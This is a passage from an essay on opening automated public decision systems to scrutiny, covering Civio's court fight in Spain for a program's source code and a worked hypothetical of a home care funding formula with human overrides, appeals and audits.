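Civio still wanted the code so it could check for other errors, but it lost twice in court. The first judge held that the released documents already showed how the system worked, and dismissed the alleged errors as unfounded. In the judge's view, an incomplete calculation was not a refusal, because the applicant could then supply documents. The government also argued that publishing the code would help attackers reach sensitive records, such as those of domestic violence victims. According to Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024),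 the official report warned that someone might use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency. The two defeats left Civio with €3,500 in costs.

*Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), from Spain's highest ordinary court, the Tribunal Supremo, reversed those decisions in September 2025. The judges accepted that publishing code carries some risk, but said that this is true of any program, so if a general risk were enough to refuse access, nobody could ever obtain the code of a public system. They also thought that outside scrutiny could expose weaknesses early, and that a confidentiality agreement could reduce the danger of misuse. Their most important argument was that an authority must give reasons for its decisions, and when a program decides, those reasons lie in the parameters that its designers wrote into the code. The court added that Spain had no independent body to check such programs.

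Civio won its case but was still waiting for the code at the end of 2025, according to its review of the year. In August 2026 it was preparing new requests and documenting which authorities were resisting the judgment (Vink, *Hidden automated decisions for social services*, 2026). The judgment is binding only in Spain. France has treated source code as a releasable public document since 2016, though its courts have sometimes blocked access (FSFE, *The social value of the freedom to study source code in the Spanish Court*, 2026).

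Source code helps experts, but a formula and test cases can help many more people. A test case might describe an 81-year-old woman who lives alone, falls every week and sees poorly, and give her level as 4. A programmer can use this case to check the software for malfunctions. A nurse who can't read code can use it to object to the rule itself, because level 4 is too low for that woman.

Civio could build its own tool because the rules for the discount were public. When Australia's home care scheme began, nobody outside the health department could have done the same, because the legal rules left out the regression equations. Publishing a formula makes it easier for people to tailor their answers. This risk is small when the facts come from tax records, but larger when an assessor must rely on someone's word about how often they fall. Checking a random sample of answers is a better response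 than hiding the formula.

### A funding assessment, redesigned

These choices can work together in a hypothetical home care service that assesses 10,000 people a year. Its legal purpose is to help older people live safely at home and to protect the health of relatives who care for them. The formula and 200 test cases are public. Level 4 is worth $30,000 a year and level 5 is worth $40,000.

An assessor visits Mavis, completes the form and records her own judgement, level 5, because Mavis falls often and cannot see what she might trip over. The program shows its result only after she has done this. Mavis has 47 points, and level 5 starts at 50, so the formula puts her at level 4.

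Since the program's level is lower than the assessor's, the case goes to a second official, whom the software picks at random from another office. He checks the answers and the calculation, finds both correct, and then applies the test for substitution. The formula gives 2 points for falls and 1 for poor eyesight but nothing extra for having both, and Mavis has already broken a wrist on her own steps. He sets level 5 and explains in a few sentences why level 4 would leave her unsafe and why she does not need level 6. If he had kept level 4, he would have had to answer the same questions. Mavis gets a letter with both levels, his reasons and a phone number for an independent advocate.

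Joan's daughter helps her every morning, so the formula treats much of Joan's need as met and puts her at level 3. The assessor proposes level 4 because the daughter injured her back lifting Joan and still lifts her. The second official refuses because the daughter is still helping. Joan appeals to a tribunal that is independent of the agency, has the same power as the official and applies the same test. The stated purpose includes the health of carers, so the tribunal sets level 4 itself. It does not send the case back for another assessment, because accurate answers would produce level 3 again.

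Over the year, officials substitute a level in 400 cases, and 60 of those mention falls together with poor eyesight. The 60 come from 35 different assessors, so one person's generosity cannot explain them. The duty to revise now applies. The agency picks 200 people who have both problems, most of whom never got a substitution, and asks experienced assessors to judge their needs without seeing their levels. They think the formula is too low for 120 of them. The agency adds a term to the formula:

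points = 2 × falls + 1 × eyesight + 3 × (falls × eyesight)

where each factor is 1 if the person has the problem and 0 if not. Mavis would now get 6 points for the two problems instead of 3, which takes her to 50 and puts her at level 5 without an override. After testing the new formula on fresh cases, the agency recalculates the level of everyone who has both problems, whether or not they have complained. Joan's circumstances are rarer, and people like her will still need an official or the tribunal.

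An assessor might favour people she likes, or those who argue best, so she cannot approve her own proposal or choose who will. Both officials must declare any connection with the person being assessed. Each year, auditors remove the names from a random sample of substitutions and refusals and judge them again. They also compare how often people in different offices and ethnic groups receive substitutions, after allowing for their answers, and review 200 cases in which nobody proposed a change. If assessors start recording a high level for everyone to trigger a second look, the audit will show that they consistently record higher levels than their colleagues.

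If each of the 400 substitutions adds $10,000, they cost $4 million in the first year, about 1.3 per cent of a $300 million budget. To safeguard its spending, the agency sets aside $4.5 million at the start, so the average person gets $450 a year less than they otherwise would. Because people usually keep their levels, the second year's substitutions add to the first year's, and the continuing cost has to move into the main budget. The extra work is more modest, at about 3,300 hours or roughly two full-time staff, based on ten minutes to record each first judgement and two hours for each of 800 proposals.

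If officials have spent three-quarters of the reserve by mid-year, the agency must tell the government, which can add money or publicly tighten the test. Officials do not stop when the money runs out, as they would under a strict ration, because Mavis's safety would then depend on the month she applied. This works only because a government can find more money. A transplant service cannot add livers this way, so it would have to weigh each substitution against the patient who would lose the organ.

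The figures are invented, and the arrangement could be slower or more expensive than it looks here. The agency could test it by starting in half of its regions, chosen at random, and bringing in the rest a year later. It could then compare injuries, moves into nursing homes and spending between the two halves. People in the later regions would wait a year for a power that might have helped them, but the agency would know whether the power was worth extending.
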